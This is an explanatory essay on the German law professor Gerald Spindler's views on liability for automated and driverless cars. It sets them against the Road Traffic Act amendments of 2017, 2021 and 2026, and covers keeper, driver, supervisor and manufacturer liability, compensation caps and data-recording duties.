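# Gerald Spindler on liability for automated and autonomous vehicles under German law

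## Gerald Spindler and the German rules on self-driving cars

Gerald Spindler (1960–2023) was a German law professor who wrote on liability for software, robots and self-driving cars. Germany had a complete set of rules for car accidents long before software could steer, and those rules were written for human drivers. Spindler asked whether they still work without a driver, and where the legislature would have to act. The German parliament has since changed the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), the statute that governs the use of motor vehicles and liability for the accidents they cause. A 2017 amendment covers cars whose driver may look away from the road, and a 2021 Act covers vehicles that need no driver.

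Spindler studied law and economics and came to the University of Göttingen in 1997. According to the university's *Chair Holder* page, his chair covered civil law, commercial and economic law, comparative law, and multimedia and telecommunication law, and his department worked mainly on e-commerce law. *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023), published by the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, lists corporate and capital markets law first among his fields. He advised German and European legislators. The membership list of the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019) includes him as one of the fifteen members of its New Technologies Formation, which dealt with artificial intelligence and other digital technology. He died suddenly on 11 September 2023, aged 62.

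Five of his texts bear on vehicles:

- an article of 2015 in the journal *Computer und Recht*, on robots and self-driving cars;
- the slides of a lecture, Spindler (2016), *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge* ("self-steering vehicles"), on the website of the Würzburg law faculty;
- a chapter on the liability of users and on strict liability, Spindler (2019), *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things*;
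- an update on liability for autonomous systems, Spindler (2020), *Haftung für autonome Systeme*;
- a paper of 2023 on the European Commission's liability proposals, in the volume by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, *Liability for AI*.

The article and the lecture came before both the 2017 and 2021 changes to the Road Traffic Act. The 2019 and 2020 chapters appeared between the two changes, and only the last paper came after both. The lecture is the fullest of the freely available texts on vehicles among these works. Its slides are dated 7 January 2016, presumably the day of the talk, but do not identify the event. Their ten pages of keywords give Spindler's positions clearly, but often only outline his reasons. They describe the law before it had special provisions for automated cars, so they cannot be taken as his opinion of the later rules.

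### Who pays after an ordinary accident

Suppose a woman lends her car to her adult son. He glances at his phone, misses a red light and hits a cyclist.

The son is liable because he did something wrong. This is fault liability, which requires intent or negligence. The injured person normally has to prove fault, but section 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that a driver was at fault unless he shows that he took proper care. The son will not be able to show this because he was holding a phone.

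His mother is liable too, although she was at home and did nothing wrong. She is the keeper (Halter), the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and controls its use, and who is often the owner. Section 7 makes the keeper liable for harm the car causes in operation. This is strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung). The law permits a dangerous activity, and in exchange whoever carries it on must pay for the damage it causes, even without proof of fault. Force majeure would excuse her. The research service of the German parliament (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that a failure of the car's own technology generally would not excuse her, because it is one of the risks of running a car.

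If the son drives carefully but the brakes fail because of a design error, he can probably avoid liability. His mother remains liable, and the cyclist can also sue the manufacturer on two grounds. The Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz, ProdHaftG), which is based on an EU directive, makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. Producer's liability in tort, under section 823 of the Civil Code (BGB), requires fault. It arises when a manufacturer neglects its duties to design the product safely, instruct users properly or monitor the product once it is on the market.

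In practice the cyclist may never deal with any of them, because every car in Germany must carry liability insurance and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. If the brakes caused the accident, the insurer will then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, a claim known as recourse. This second dispute, over who finally bears the cost, can continue long after the cyclist has been paid.

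Spindler builds on this arrangement. He considers only tort law, not a buyer's contractual claims against a seller, and names six parties: keeper, driver, insurer, car maker, software maker and network operator. The brake accident already involves the first four. He treats software makers as suppliers to the car maker, like the firms that provide maps, and examines what they owe to an injured person and to the car maker. He lists the network operator, presumably the company that carries the car's data traffic, but does not analyse it separately.

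### Software that adapts within limits

Spindler treats self-driving cars as part of a larger subject, "intelligent agents" and robots. In his view, they differ from a car with bad brakes in how their software behaves. Developers do not fix every parameter of such software in advance. It can learn, adjust to new surroundings and pick up the driver's preferences, but it cannot fundamentally reprogram itself. Spindler mentions "preferences and goals" alongside this limit, apparently meaning that these stay as the developers set them. He adds that nobody can write perfect software, a problem that is much older than self-driving cars and becomes many times worse in systems whose actions people can only partly foresee.

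Negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen and prevented. The less predictable the software, the harder it is to blame the driver who relied on it or the programmer who wrote it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the keeper is liable whether or not anyone could have foreseen the accident. The limit on reprogramming also matters, though Spindler draws no explicit conclusion from it in the slides. If the car's goals remain those its developers gave it, there is little reason to treat it as an independent actor that relieves the company that designed it or the keeper who chose to use it of responsibility.

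Spindler's description does not distinguish between learning in the laboratory before sale and learning on the road afterwards, although a car can hardly learn its own driver's preferences except in use. The difference could matter considerably to the manufacturer, because a car that had no defect when it was sold may behave differently a year later.

### The 2017 amendment: a driver who may look away

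The engineers' association SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere and under all conditions). Up to Level 2, the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain situations and prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4, the system does not need the driver's help within the conditions it is designed for, because it can always bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

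When Spindler gave his lecture, the legality of Level 3 driving was doubtful in Germany. An earlier paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describes it as impermissible, or at least problematic, before the reforms of 2016 and 2017. The first reform, a change to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act followed on 21 June 2017.

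Section 1a of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's edition, permits the operation of a car by means of a "highly or fully automated driving function" as long as people use the function as intended. A system built for motorways, for instance, must not be used on country roads. Once the driver has switched the system on, it has to control the car's speed and steering and obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. The driver must be able to override it or switch it off at any time. The system must also recognise when a human needs to take the wheel, signal this early enough, and warn against any use that contradicts the system description. In that description, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets all these conditions.

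Section 1a expressly states that anyone who activates the function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even when not steering by hand. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but has to stay alert enough to take over without delay. The driver must take over when the system signals for it, or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for intended use no longer hold.

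"Fully automated" is therefore a misleading label, since it never meant driverless in the 2017 law. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated" and leaves the driver's duties unchanged. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 with amendments on other points, and the Bundesrat consented on 8 May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). According to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026), the new wording took effect on 1 July. Older judgments and articles, including Spindler's, use other terms.

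### The 2021 Act: a supervisor who does not drive

The 2021 Act added sections 1d to 1l, which cover vehicles with an "autonomous driving function". Section 1d defines such a vehicle as one that can perform the driving task without a driver in a defined operating area, which corresponds to Level 4. The operating area is a specific stretch of public road space, and the vehicle may not drive outside it. Under section 1e, the vehicle may operate only if it has the prescribed equipment, an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA), an operating area approved by the competent authority, and an ordinary registration. Since the 2026 amendment, an EU type approval can replace the German operating permit.

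The Act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht). Section 1d defines the supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and can approve driving manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to be on board.

A driverless shuttle may find a delivery van blocking its lane and be able to pass only by crossing a solid line. Because that would break a traffic rule, the shuttle must put itself into what the Act calls a minimal-risk condition by stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data on the situation. The supervisor assesses the proposal and approves it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then carries out the manoeuvre by itself. In other situations that the equipment cannot handle,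 the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and stop instead if it would put people at risk. The vehicle must also stop if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. Passengers can also deactivate the vehicle.

Under section 1e, the vehicle's equipment must work without permanent monitoring, and most of the supervisor's duties in section 1f begin with a signal from the vehicle, such as a proposed manoeuvre or a prompt to deactivate. On that wording, a supervisor is not careless merely because nobody was watching a screen at the moment of a collision. The law firm CMS therefore seems to overstate the role in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, where it describes someone who must monitor the vehicle. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, compare the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch. The kill switch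 fits well, but the remote control is less apt because the supervisor approves or specifies manoeuvres and the vehicle performs them. Remote steering has had its own regulation since 2025.

Much of the remaining work falls to companies. The keeper must have the systems serviced regularly and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, show that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack and offer training for the people who run it. Kriebitz and colleagues conclude that the Act suits corporate and public operators much better than private owners, and regard it as a cautious first step. The digital industry association Bitkom proposes in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies also be allowed to serve as technical supervisors, so that operators can divide the work among staff as fleets grow.

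Such fleets do not exist in Germany yet. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle there held a Level 4 operating permit. Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia carries passengers in self-driving minibuses in Hamburg, but with a safety driver on board, as Radio Hamburg reports in *Moia bietet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen an*. In early November 2026 the city's transport authority was still arranging to discuss the conditions for driverless taxis with eight providers, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. Mercedes-Benz and BMW each obtained approval for a Level 3 system and sold it as an extra for around 6,000 euros, but in early 2026 they announced that they were dropping it because it cost too much and too few customers wanted it.

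## Claims against the keeper and the driver

People injured by a car in automated mode have their first claim against its keeper, and that claim does not depend on what caused the accident. Suppose such a car veers off a motorway into a rest area, injures four people and sets a building on fire while the driver is reading, which section 1b permits. The four can claim compensation from the keeper before anyone knows whether the software failed, a sensor was dirty or the driver missed a warning.

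### What the injured person has to show

Under section 7 of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (StVG), claimants must show that a motor vehicle in operation killed or injured someone or damaged property, and that the defendant is its keeper. Purely financial loss, such as that of a haulier delayed by the resulting traffic jam, is not covered. The section does not distinguish between human and computer control (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909, current to May 2026).

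Gless and Janal (2016), in *Hochautomatisiertes und autonomes Autofahren*, argue that "operation" covers both the mechanical risks of a car and the risks of steering it, whether a person or software steers. The claimant has to prove only that the operation of the car caused the accident. If the court cannot establish whether a worn part, the driver or the software was to blame, the keeper bears that uncertainty. Gless and Janal consider this fair because a keeper who runs such a car also creates the risk that nobody can explain an accident afterwards.

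Section 8 bars claims under section 7 by anyone who was helping to operate the vehicle, which in an ordinary car mainly means the driver. The reader in the automated car is still its driver under section 1a and so probably has no claim against the keeper for their own injuries, although a passenger in the next seat does. A victim who was partly at fault receives less. Victims also lose their rights under the Act if they do not report the accident to the liable party within two months of learning of the damage and who is liable, unless the delay was not their fault or the liable party learned of the accident another way.

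### Is a hacking attack force majeure?

The keeper is not liable if force majeure caused the accident. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examines the three elements of this exception, which are that the influence must be external, exceptional and unavoidable. A software fault normally does not meet the first element because it comes from within the car. An attack that takes over the brakes by radio is harder to classify.

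Klimke (2015), in *Rechtliche Probleme des autonomen Fahrens*, leaned towards treating hacking as force majeure, since a hacker interferes from outside much as a saboteur does. But Klimke also noted that a security gap might always count as a defect in the car itself, and that hacking might resemble unauthorised use, for which section 7 has a separate rule. Under that rule, someone who uses a car without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, and the keeper remains liable only if their own fault made the use possible. The usual example is a keeper who leaves the key in the ignition.

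Gless and Janal propose changing the law so that a hacker who gains technical control of the car counts as a user and is liable. They argue that the keeper should also stay liable while the car physically remains with them, because remote interference is a typical risk of running a self-driving car. The keeper should not be liable if the attacker also takes physical possession and the keeper did nothing careless to allow it.

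Their solution protects victims better. If hacking counted as force majeure, the four people at the rest area would be left with a claim against a hacker whom the police may never identify, and perhaps a difficult one against the manufacturer. The 2021 Act gives their view some support but does not settle the question. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have protected radio links and to stop safely if someone gains unauthorised access to them. A hack is difficult to call exceptional when the statute requires the vehicle to be ready for one. Spindler's lecture does not discuss hacking.

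Networked cars raise a similar problem without an attacker. Klimke gives the example of a car that brakes hard after receiving a false obstacle warning from the car ahead or from roadside equipment, and a third car runs into it. Klimke disagrees with writers who regard the false message as force majeure, arguing that such errors are a typical risk of networked traffic. Section 17 also applies because the third car has a keeper too. Liability between keepers can lapse if the accident was unavoidable even with the greatest care, but not if it resulted from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. Klimke suggests that roadside transmitters might count as part of that equipment, as the car's extended "eyes".

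### Spindler's case for keeping the keeper liable

Spindler saw no reason in principle to give up strict liability for self-driving cars. Legislators introduced it for the motor car because people were using a dangerous technology that they could not fully control, and he thought the same was true of self-driving software. Victims can also do little to protect themselves, while the keeper decides whether to use the technology.

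The first two points explain why a victim should receive compensation without proving fault, but they would equally support strict liability for the manufacturer. Only the keeper's decision to use the car is a reason to hold the keeper liable in particular. That reason is weaker when the manufacturer can change the car's behaviour with an update that the keeper neither chose nor understands.

Gless and Janal cite Spindler's 2015 article for the view that autonomous driving leaves the basis of keeper liability intact. They add that the keeper still benefits from the car and controls its physical condition and where and when it travels. Worn tyres can still cause accidents, as can people who make mistakes when they take over from the system. Manufacturers are not liable for such accidents, so a rule that covered only software would leave a gap in liability. The keeper is also easy for a victim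 to identify.

They also reject the idea of making the car itself a legal person with its own insurance. They argue that money assigned to a car would lie idle except to pay premiums or damages. Citing Spindler's article again, they add that somebody would still have to sign the insurance contract on the car's behalf. The keeper would end up acting as the car's representative, and the victim would be no better off than under the present system.

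The main objection Spindler considered was that strict liability is excessive for autonomous vehicles and so holds back innovation. He accepted that this argument was sound in the early phases of industrialisation, but pointed out that the motor car came into mass use under strict liability. The Act also caps a keeper's liability. Insurers pool information about accidents, learn from it and can put pressure on manufacturers as well as keepers. He therefore considered the position of cars much better than that of other information technology, particularly IT security.

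The history shows that mass motoring is compatible with strict liability, but it does not establish how quickly cars would have spread without strict liability. The insurance argument is stronger, because a keeper pays a predictable premium instead of facing an unpredictable claim. Insurers can also use premiums to reward safer systems, if they can tell from their data which systems are safer. According to Gless and Janal, Spindler's 2015 article answered the objection by arguing that the risk of civil liability encourages better innovation, because manufacturers who fear it work more carefully.

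Later developments in Germany give the objection little support. Mercedes-Benz and BMW blamed cost and weak demand when they withdrew their Level 3 systems. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed studies and industry statements in 2026 and found that the main obstacle to a wider launch was the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, without which manufacturers cannot sell such cars profitably abroad. On liability, they stress the difficulty of dividing costs between insurers and manufacturers, and they regard keeper liability as an advantage of German law.

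### When a driver is excused

The injured people can also claim against the driver. Section 18 covers the same harm as section 7 and presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This is often difficult in an ordinary car, because a person steered it into the rest area. In an automated car, the driver has the obvious answer that "it was the software", as Spindler put it.

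Spindler argued that drivers could in principle defend themselves by blaming faulty software, because they may have been unable to foresee what it would do. The outcome depended on the case, and a driver who had noticed the system steering wrongly before could hardly claim that the next error was unforeseeable. The driver also had to take all reasonable precautions before and during the journey, including checking, updating and observing the system. The driver had to prove that the software was faulty, while the victim could probably rely on prima facie evidence, which lets a court infer fault from the typical course of events.

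Spindler argued that a legal duty to be ready at every second to correct the car would make self-driving impossible in practice. A driver under such a duty has to watch the road as closely as one who steers, and so gains almost nothing from the system.

Spindler proposed applying the principle of justified reliance (Vertrauensgrundsatz), which German law uses where people divide work. A surgeon, for example, may generally rely on the anaesthetist and does not have to check every dose, but must react if something is visibly wrong. The principle would likewise let a driver leave the steering to the system until there was a reason to doubt it.

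The analogy is imperfect because a surgeon's trust rests on the anaesthetist's training and personal responsibility for mistakes, and software has no such responsibility. The driver's trust has to rest on something else, such as official approval, the manufacturer's instructions and the car's record so far. Spindler also did not explain in the lecture how observing the system during the journey fits with the freedom not to be constantly ready. The two are compatible if observing means noticing warnings and obvious malfunctions, which is also the most natural reading of the reliance principle.

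Gless and Janal arrived at a similar standard. They would blame a driver who ignores a signal to take over, fails to supervise a system that still needs supervision, knowingly keeps driving with a faulty system, or installs third-party software to get round the manufacturer's limits. Knowing, as everyone does, that any technology can fail would not be enough. They add that the duty of care could one day be reversed, so that a person who insists on steering in situations where automated driving has become normal might be negligent for doing so.

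### What section 1b changed

The 2017 amendment defined the driver in section 1a and so made clear that the person in the driver's seat of an automated car is still a driver. The Federal Court of Justice had earlier held, in a case about a driving instructor with a mobile phone, that a driver must operate at least some of the vehicle's essential controls and that supervision alone was not enough. Klimke thought the ruling might apply to automated cars too. In that case, the presumption of fault in section 18 would not have applied, and the victim would have had to prove that a human was in control or had carelessly failed to take over.

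Section 1b then addressed part of Spindler's point about constant readiness. A driver who is allowed to look away, for example to read a report, no longer has to watch every movement for the system's mistakes, but must stay awake and able to take over.

The 2017 rules removed most of the burden Spindler objected to if, by readiness, he meant being prepared to correct the car on one's own initiative at any second. If he meant having to be available at all, the burden remained. The text of the lecture allows either reading, although the second would have ruled out nearly every Level 3 system.

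At Level 3 the warning to take over usually comes only seconds in advance, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. A paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag explains that taking over "without delay" means acting without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged in each case. A driver who is reading when the warning comes and takes the wheel at once has done what the law requires, even if the car crashes before they can steer it clear, but a driver who first reads to the end of the paragraph has probably hesitated culpably.

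"Obvious circumstances" are harder to define. A driver reading a report may not notice the car drifting towards the hard shoulder, but would have seen it immediately on looking up. If courts expect such drivers to look up regularly, they will bring back part of the old duty to watch the road. If they ask only what a driver who is legitimately reading would notice, such as violent braking or a loud noise, section 1b comes close to the reliance principle Spindler proposed.

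### No driver: liability at Level 4

While a vehicle with an autonomous driving function drives itself, it has no driver who could be liable under section 18, but the keeper remains strictly liable. The 2021 bill, as printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future, so the keeper will usually be a company. This fits Spindler's argument, since a company that buys a fleet chooses the technology more deliberately than someone who orders a car with an optional extra.

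The presumption that the driver was at fault does not extend to the technical supervisor. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that supervisors are liable only under section 823 of the Civil Code, if they intentionally or negligently breach their duties. If a shuttle proposes to pass a parked van and the supervisor approves, although the data clearly show an oncoming motorcycle, the motorcyclist can sue the supervisor but has to prove negligence. This can be difficult for someone who does not know what was on the supervisor's screen.

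The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, wanted to bring the supervisor into the liability system of the Road Traffic Act. Eva Lux of the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia reported this at the German traffic-law conference in January 2023, and her summary appears in the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/ Haftung beim autonomen Fahren*. The change would make little difference to most victims, because they can claim from the keeper's insurer without proving anything about the supervisor. It would help victims whose losses exceed the cap on the keeper's liability only if the presumption of fault also applied to claims under section 823, which have no cap.

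The 2021 Act amended the Compulsory Insurance Act (Pflichtversicherungsgesetz) so that the keeper's liability insurance must also cover the supervisor. This helps ensure that a successful claim can be paid even if the supervisor is an employee on an ordinary salary. The keeper can also be liable for fault. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, a keeper who neglects the maintenance duties in section 1f may owe damages under the Civil Code as well as under section 7.

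A smaller change narrows section 8's exemption from strict liability for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour on level ground, such as some farm and construction machinery. The exemption would also have covered slow driverless shuttles, leaving their passengers and other road users to prove fault. It no longer applies to a vehicle with an autonomous driving function while the vehicle is operating autonomously, but it still applies when a person drives the same vehicle manually.

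### How far the money goes

Section 12 limits the compensation that victims can claim from the keeper under strict liability. The limits are ordinarily 5 million euros for death and injury and 1 million for property damage per accident, however many people it injures. They rise to 10 million and 2 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the damage or if the damage occurred during the operation of an autonomous driving function.

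Suppose the accident at the rest area causes 12 million euros of injury and 1.5 million euros of property damage.

| Million euros | Loss | Covered by ordinary caps | Covered by caps for automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | 12.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Property | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Left uncovered | – | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The higher caps leave 2 million euros of injury damage uncovered. The property claim is half a million euros below its cap, but the injured people cannot use that remainder because the two caps are separate. The four injured people share the shortfall in proportion to their losses. If one has lost 6 million euros and the other three 2 million each, the first receives 5 million and the others about 1.67 million each.

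A claim against the driver under section 18 does not raise the limit, since the same caps apply. To recover the missing 2 million, the victims would have to prove fault under the Civil Code or claim against the manufacturer. The higher caps apply only if the automated function caused the damage. If the driver had switched that function off just before the crash, the keeper might owe 6 million instead of 11.5 million, so both sides have a strong interest in the car's record of whether the driver or the system was in control.

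After an ordinary crash, victims can often prove that the driver was careless and claim without limit under section 823. The driver of an automated car may have done nothing wrong, so victims may be unable to avoid the cap this way. This is a more convincing reason for doubling the caps than the one the Wissenschaftliche Dienste give, which is compensation for increased risk, because a crash is not obviously more expensive when software was steering. Spindler cited the caps in defence of keeper liability before the higher ones existed. His argument still works, but the keeper's maximum exposure in automated driving is now twice as high.

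In paid transport, the cap on the keeper's liability for injury rises by 600,000 euros for each passenger beyond the eighth who is killed or injured in a commercially operated bus. The operator may not exclude or limit its liability to passengers for death or injury in its terms of carriage.

### Should someone else pay first?

Gless and Janal accept keeper liability for the present but add another possible defendant, the operator (Betreiber). They define the operator as whoever takes legal and technical responsibility for keeping the control system working, including its external data and updates. This could be the car maker or an independent software company. A garage that installs updates would not qualify, nor would a manufacturer that sells a finished car and takes on no further duties.

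They find it plausible to make the operator strictly liable for all product faults, including those of its programmers and data suppliers. In their view, whether victims should claim first from the operator instead of the keeper depends on what will cause accidents in future. If software becomes so reliable that worn mechanical parts cause most of the remaining accidents, victims should continue to claim from the keeper. If system faults become the main cause, it could be right to make the operator strictly liable for every driving error. The operator would then pay first and recover the money from the keeper when something else, such as a bald tyre, had caused the accident.

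Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, went further at the 2023 conference. Wagner argued that strict liability of manufacturers should replace keeper liability in the long run, on the principle that liability follows control. During the transition, Wagner would keep the present system because it gives victims a single, familiar place to claim, but would strengthen insurers' recourse against manufacturers.

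Lux presented to the same conference the more conservative finding of a working group set up by the federal states' justice ministers in 2015. The group concluded that no new general strict liability for manufacturers and operators of all autonomous systems was necessary. For cars, it found that keeper liability, compulsory insurance and the direct claim against the insurer already prevent unfair gaps. Martin Stadler of the insurer Allianz agreed that accident victims would continue to use section 7, which applies whether the driver or the technology failed. Insurers have an interest in a system they already run, but his point holds for victims too.

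On cars, the working group's finding matches Spindler's position, although he did see a need for reform where no strict liability exists. Wagner's principle reveals a weakness in that position, because manufacturers increasingly control the software. But this is mainly an argument about who should ultimately bear the cost. A victim gains little from a new defendant unless that defendant is as easy to find as the keeper and must also carry insurance. A robotaxi company that runs its own software may be both keeper and operator. The choice of defendant matters most for privately owned cars, whose keepers pay insurance premiums for the risks of software they cannot inspect or change.

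## Claims against the manufacturer and the use of recorded data

After the accident at the rest area, the keeper's insurer has paid 11.5 million euros and the four injured people are still 2 million euros short, so both have a reason to turn to the car's manufacturer. The insurer pays only what the keeper or driver owes, and the caps in the Road Traffic Act limit that amount. The policy itself would probably cover the missing 2 million, since German motor policies commonly cover up to 100 million euros, according to Pütz, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*.

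Claimants can sue a manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, under producer's liability in tort, or both, but an accident involving one of its cars is not enough to make it liable. A new Product Liability Act applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The car in the example reached the market earlier, so the Act of 1989 applies.

### What each route requires

Under the 1989 Act, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented it, what use was foreseeable and when it came onto the market. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not how the defect arose. The manufacturer is not liable if the car probably did not have the defect when it went on the market, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science and technology of that time (a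 development risk).

If the four people prove a defect and no exclusion applies, they can recover the missing 2 million euros from the manufacturer. The Act caps liability for injuries at 85 million euros for all the harm that the same defect causes in identical products. One crash is unlikely to reach that cap, but every car with the same software version has the same defect. Seven accidents like this one would lead to 84 million euros in injury claims, and an eighth would exceed the cap.

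The Act restricts claims for property damage more tightly. It covers only things that are normally meant for private use and that the owner mainly used privately, and the owner bears the first 500 euros of damage. If the burnt building is a motorway restaurant, its owner has no claim under the Act.

The restaurant owner can still sue in tort, which also protects commercial property. But a tort claim requires fault, and outsiders can rarely prove what went wrong inside a company. Since a 1968 judgment on a faulty poultry vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice has therefore required manufacturers to disprove their own fault once the claimant has shown that the product was defective when it left their control. The claimant still has to prove the defect, so both kinds of claim usually raise the same technical question about the software.

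The driver who was reading can also claim against the manufacturer. Spindler thought the Product Liability Act covered the driver's own injuries as well as those of third parties. This matters because section 8 of the Road Traffic Act probably bars the driver's claim against the keeper.

### Spindler on the car maker's duties

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software is a "product". Spindler thought the dispute did not matter for cars, because control software built into a car is part of the car, as in other embedded systems. A dangerous error in the software therefore makes the car defective.

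Compensation for damage to the car itself is harder to obtain. Neither the Product Liability Act nor, as a rule, tort law compensates a buyer for having received a bad product. German courts make an exception in tort when a defect in one part spreads to the sound remainder (a *weiterfressender Mangel*, or defect that "eats its way onward"). In Spindler's view, a faulty control system can count as such a part if it is separable from the car, which depends on how the car is built. A self-contained control unit might qualify, but software that is spread across the brakes, steering and cameras probably would not. Pütz and colleagues conclude that the Act excludes spreading defects altogether, so an insurer that pays for the keeper's own burnt car cannot recover that money under the Act.

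In tort, the duty to design a product safely becomes stricter as the potential danger increases, and Spindler considered that danger especially high for self-driving cars. He still saw no liability for development defects or unforeseeable dangers, but stressed that the law sets a high standard for the state of the art. He did not specify who pays instead. In the example, the insurer would have to bear the 11.5 million euros itself, and the victims would not receive the last 2 million.

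That is a large gap, since Spindler himself says that people can only partly foresee what the software will do. A court could narrow it by asking whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the general problem, not the exact failure. The manufacturer may have been unable to predict that low sun on wet lane markings would send the car into a rest area, but it knew that its software would encounter situations nobody had tested. Selling the car without a safe response to such situations could then be an ordinary design defect. Pütz and colleagues point out that there were no general standards for programming and testing driving software and too few judgments on it, which makes it difficult to say what a manufacturer could have discovered.

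Spindler described the manufacturer's duty to instruct users as intensive. Tort law also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after sale. The cars' data are the best source for this, but they also reveal where and when people drive, and he thought using them might conflict with data protection. He left open whether manufacturers must monitor accessories and parallel systems, and whether the law requires them to keep supplying updates beyond what they owe under a contract.

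The question of updates matters more for cars than for most products. People who are warned about a dangerous kettle can stop using it. A warning that a car's motorway function misreads wet markings protects other road users only if every keeper reads it and leaves the function off, whereas an update can reach the whole fleet. The 1989 Act offers little help here because it does not oblige manufacturers to monitor what they have sold. Pütz and colleagues ask whether each major update should count as putting the car on the market again. If it does not, they argue, the keeper bears the risk of later changes.

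### Software and map suppliers

Spindler also applied producer's liability to the firms that write the software or supply the maps, so an injured person can sue them as well as the car maker. These suppliers must monitor their products, but their duty to give instructions is narrower than the car maker's and depends on how much the car maker already knows.

If the car maker has paid damages, it can seek recourse from the supplier, but must prove that the supplier's component caused the accident. Suppose the map showed a motorway lane where the rest-area exit begins. The map supplier may argue that the cameras should have detected the difference, while the camera supplier may argue that the car maker's software gave the map too much weight. To address this problem, Spindler proposed keeping log files in the car. He also expected car makers to audit their suppliers intensively, as they do whenever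 several firms share the work on a product.

### Who has to explain the accident?

Anyone who argues that "the software did it" faces the same difficulty, because software, hardware and people interact and an accident may have no single obvious cause. Spindler opposed leaving victims with the burden of proof and proposed, as a general solution, reversing it and using technical logs. He saw little problem for road accidents, because victims can usually claim from the keeper.

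Logs reduce the number of accidents that nobody can explain, and a reversed burden of proof decides who loses in the cases that remain. Logs also make the reversal fairer to manufacturers, which could otherwise end up paying for accidents that happened after the driver had taken the wheel without anyone knowing.

### What the car must record

Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act, added by the 2017 amendment, now requires some of this logging in automated cars that still need a driver. Such a car must store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident. The keeper must have the data passed on to third parties who need them to assert, settle or defend against claims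 arising from the accident.

In the example, the record could look like any of these:

| Last entries before the crash | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System on, no request, no fault | The system was driving and did not ask for help | Why it left the lane, and whether the driver should have noticed |
| Request to take over six seconds before, no change of control | The driver did not take over in time | Whether six seconds were enough, and why the system needed help |
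| Driver takes over two seconds before | The driver had control at impact | Whether the crash was already unavoidable |

The record is therefore useful as evidence against the driver and for deciding whether the higher caps apply, but it provides little evidence of a defect. Section 63a does not require the car to store camera images, steering commands or the software version. The system also records a fault only if it detects one. Software that mistakes an exit for the car's own lane may be running as its developers wrote it, in which case it will log nothing unusual.

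The three-year limit can also run out before a claim under the Product Liability Act does, because such claims can survive for ten years after the product came onto the market. If a recall in the fourth year after the accident reveals the defect, the victims may still have a claim but no longer have the car's record.

Section 1g, added in 2021, goes much further for vehicles with an autonomous driving function. The keeper must store, among other things:

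- the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration;
- when the autonomous function was switched on and off;
- when the technical supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres;
- system-monitoring data, including the software version;
- weather, network delay and available bandwidth;
- commands and information that the vehicle received from outside.

The keeper must store data when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. The manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the keeper can do this. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can request the data, and people with claims from an accident can demand information from the keeper.

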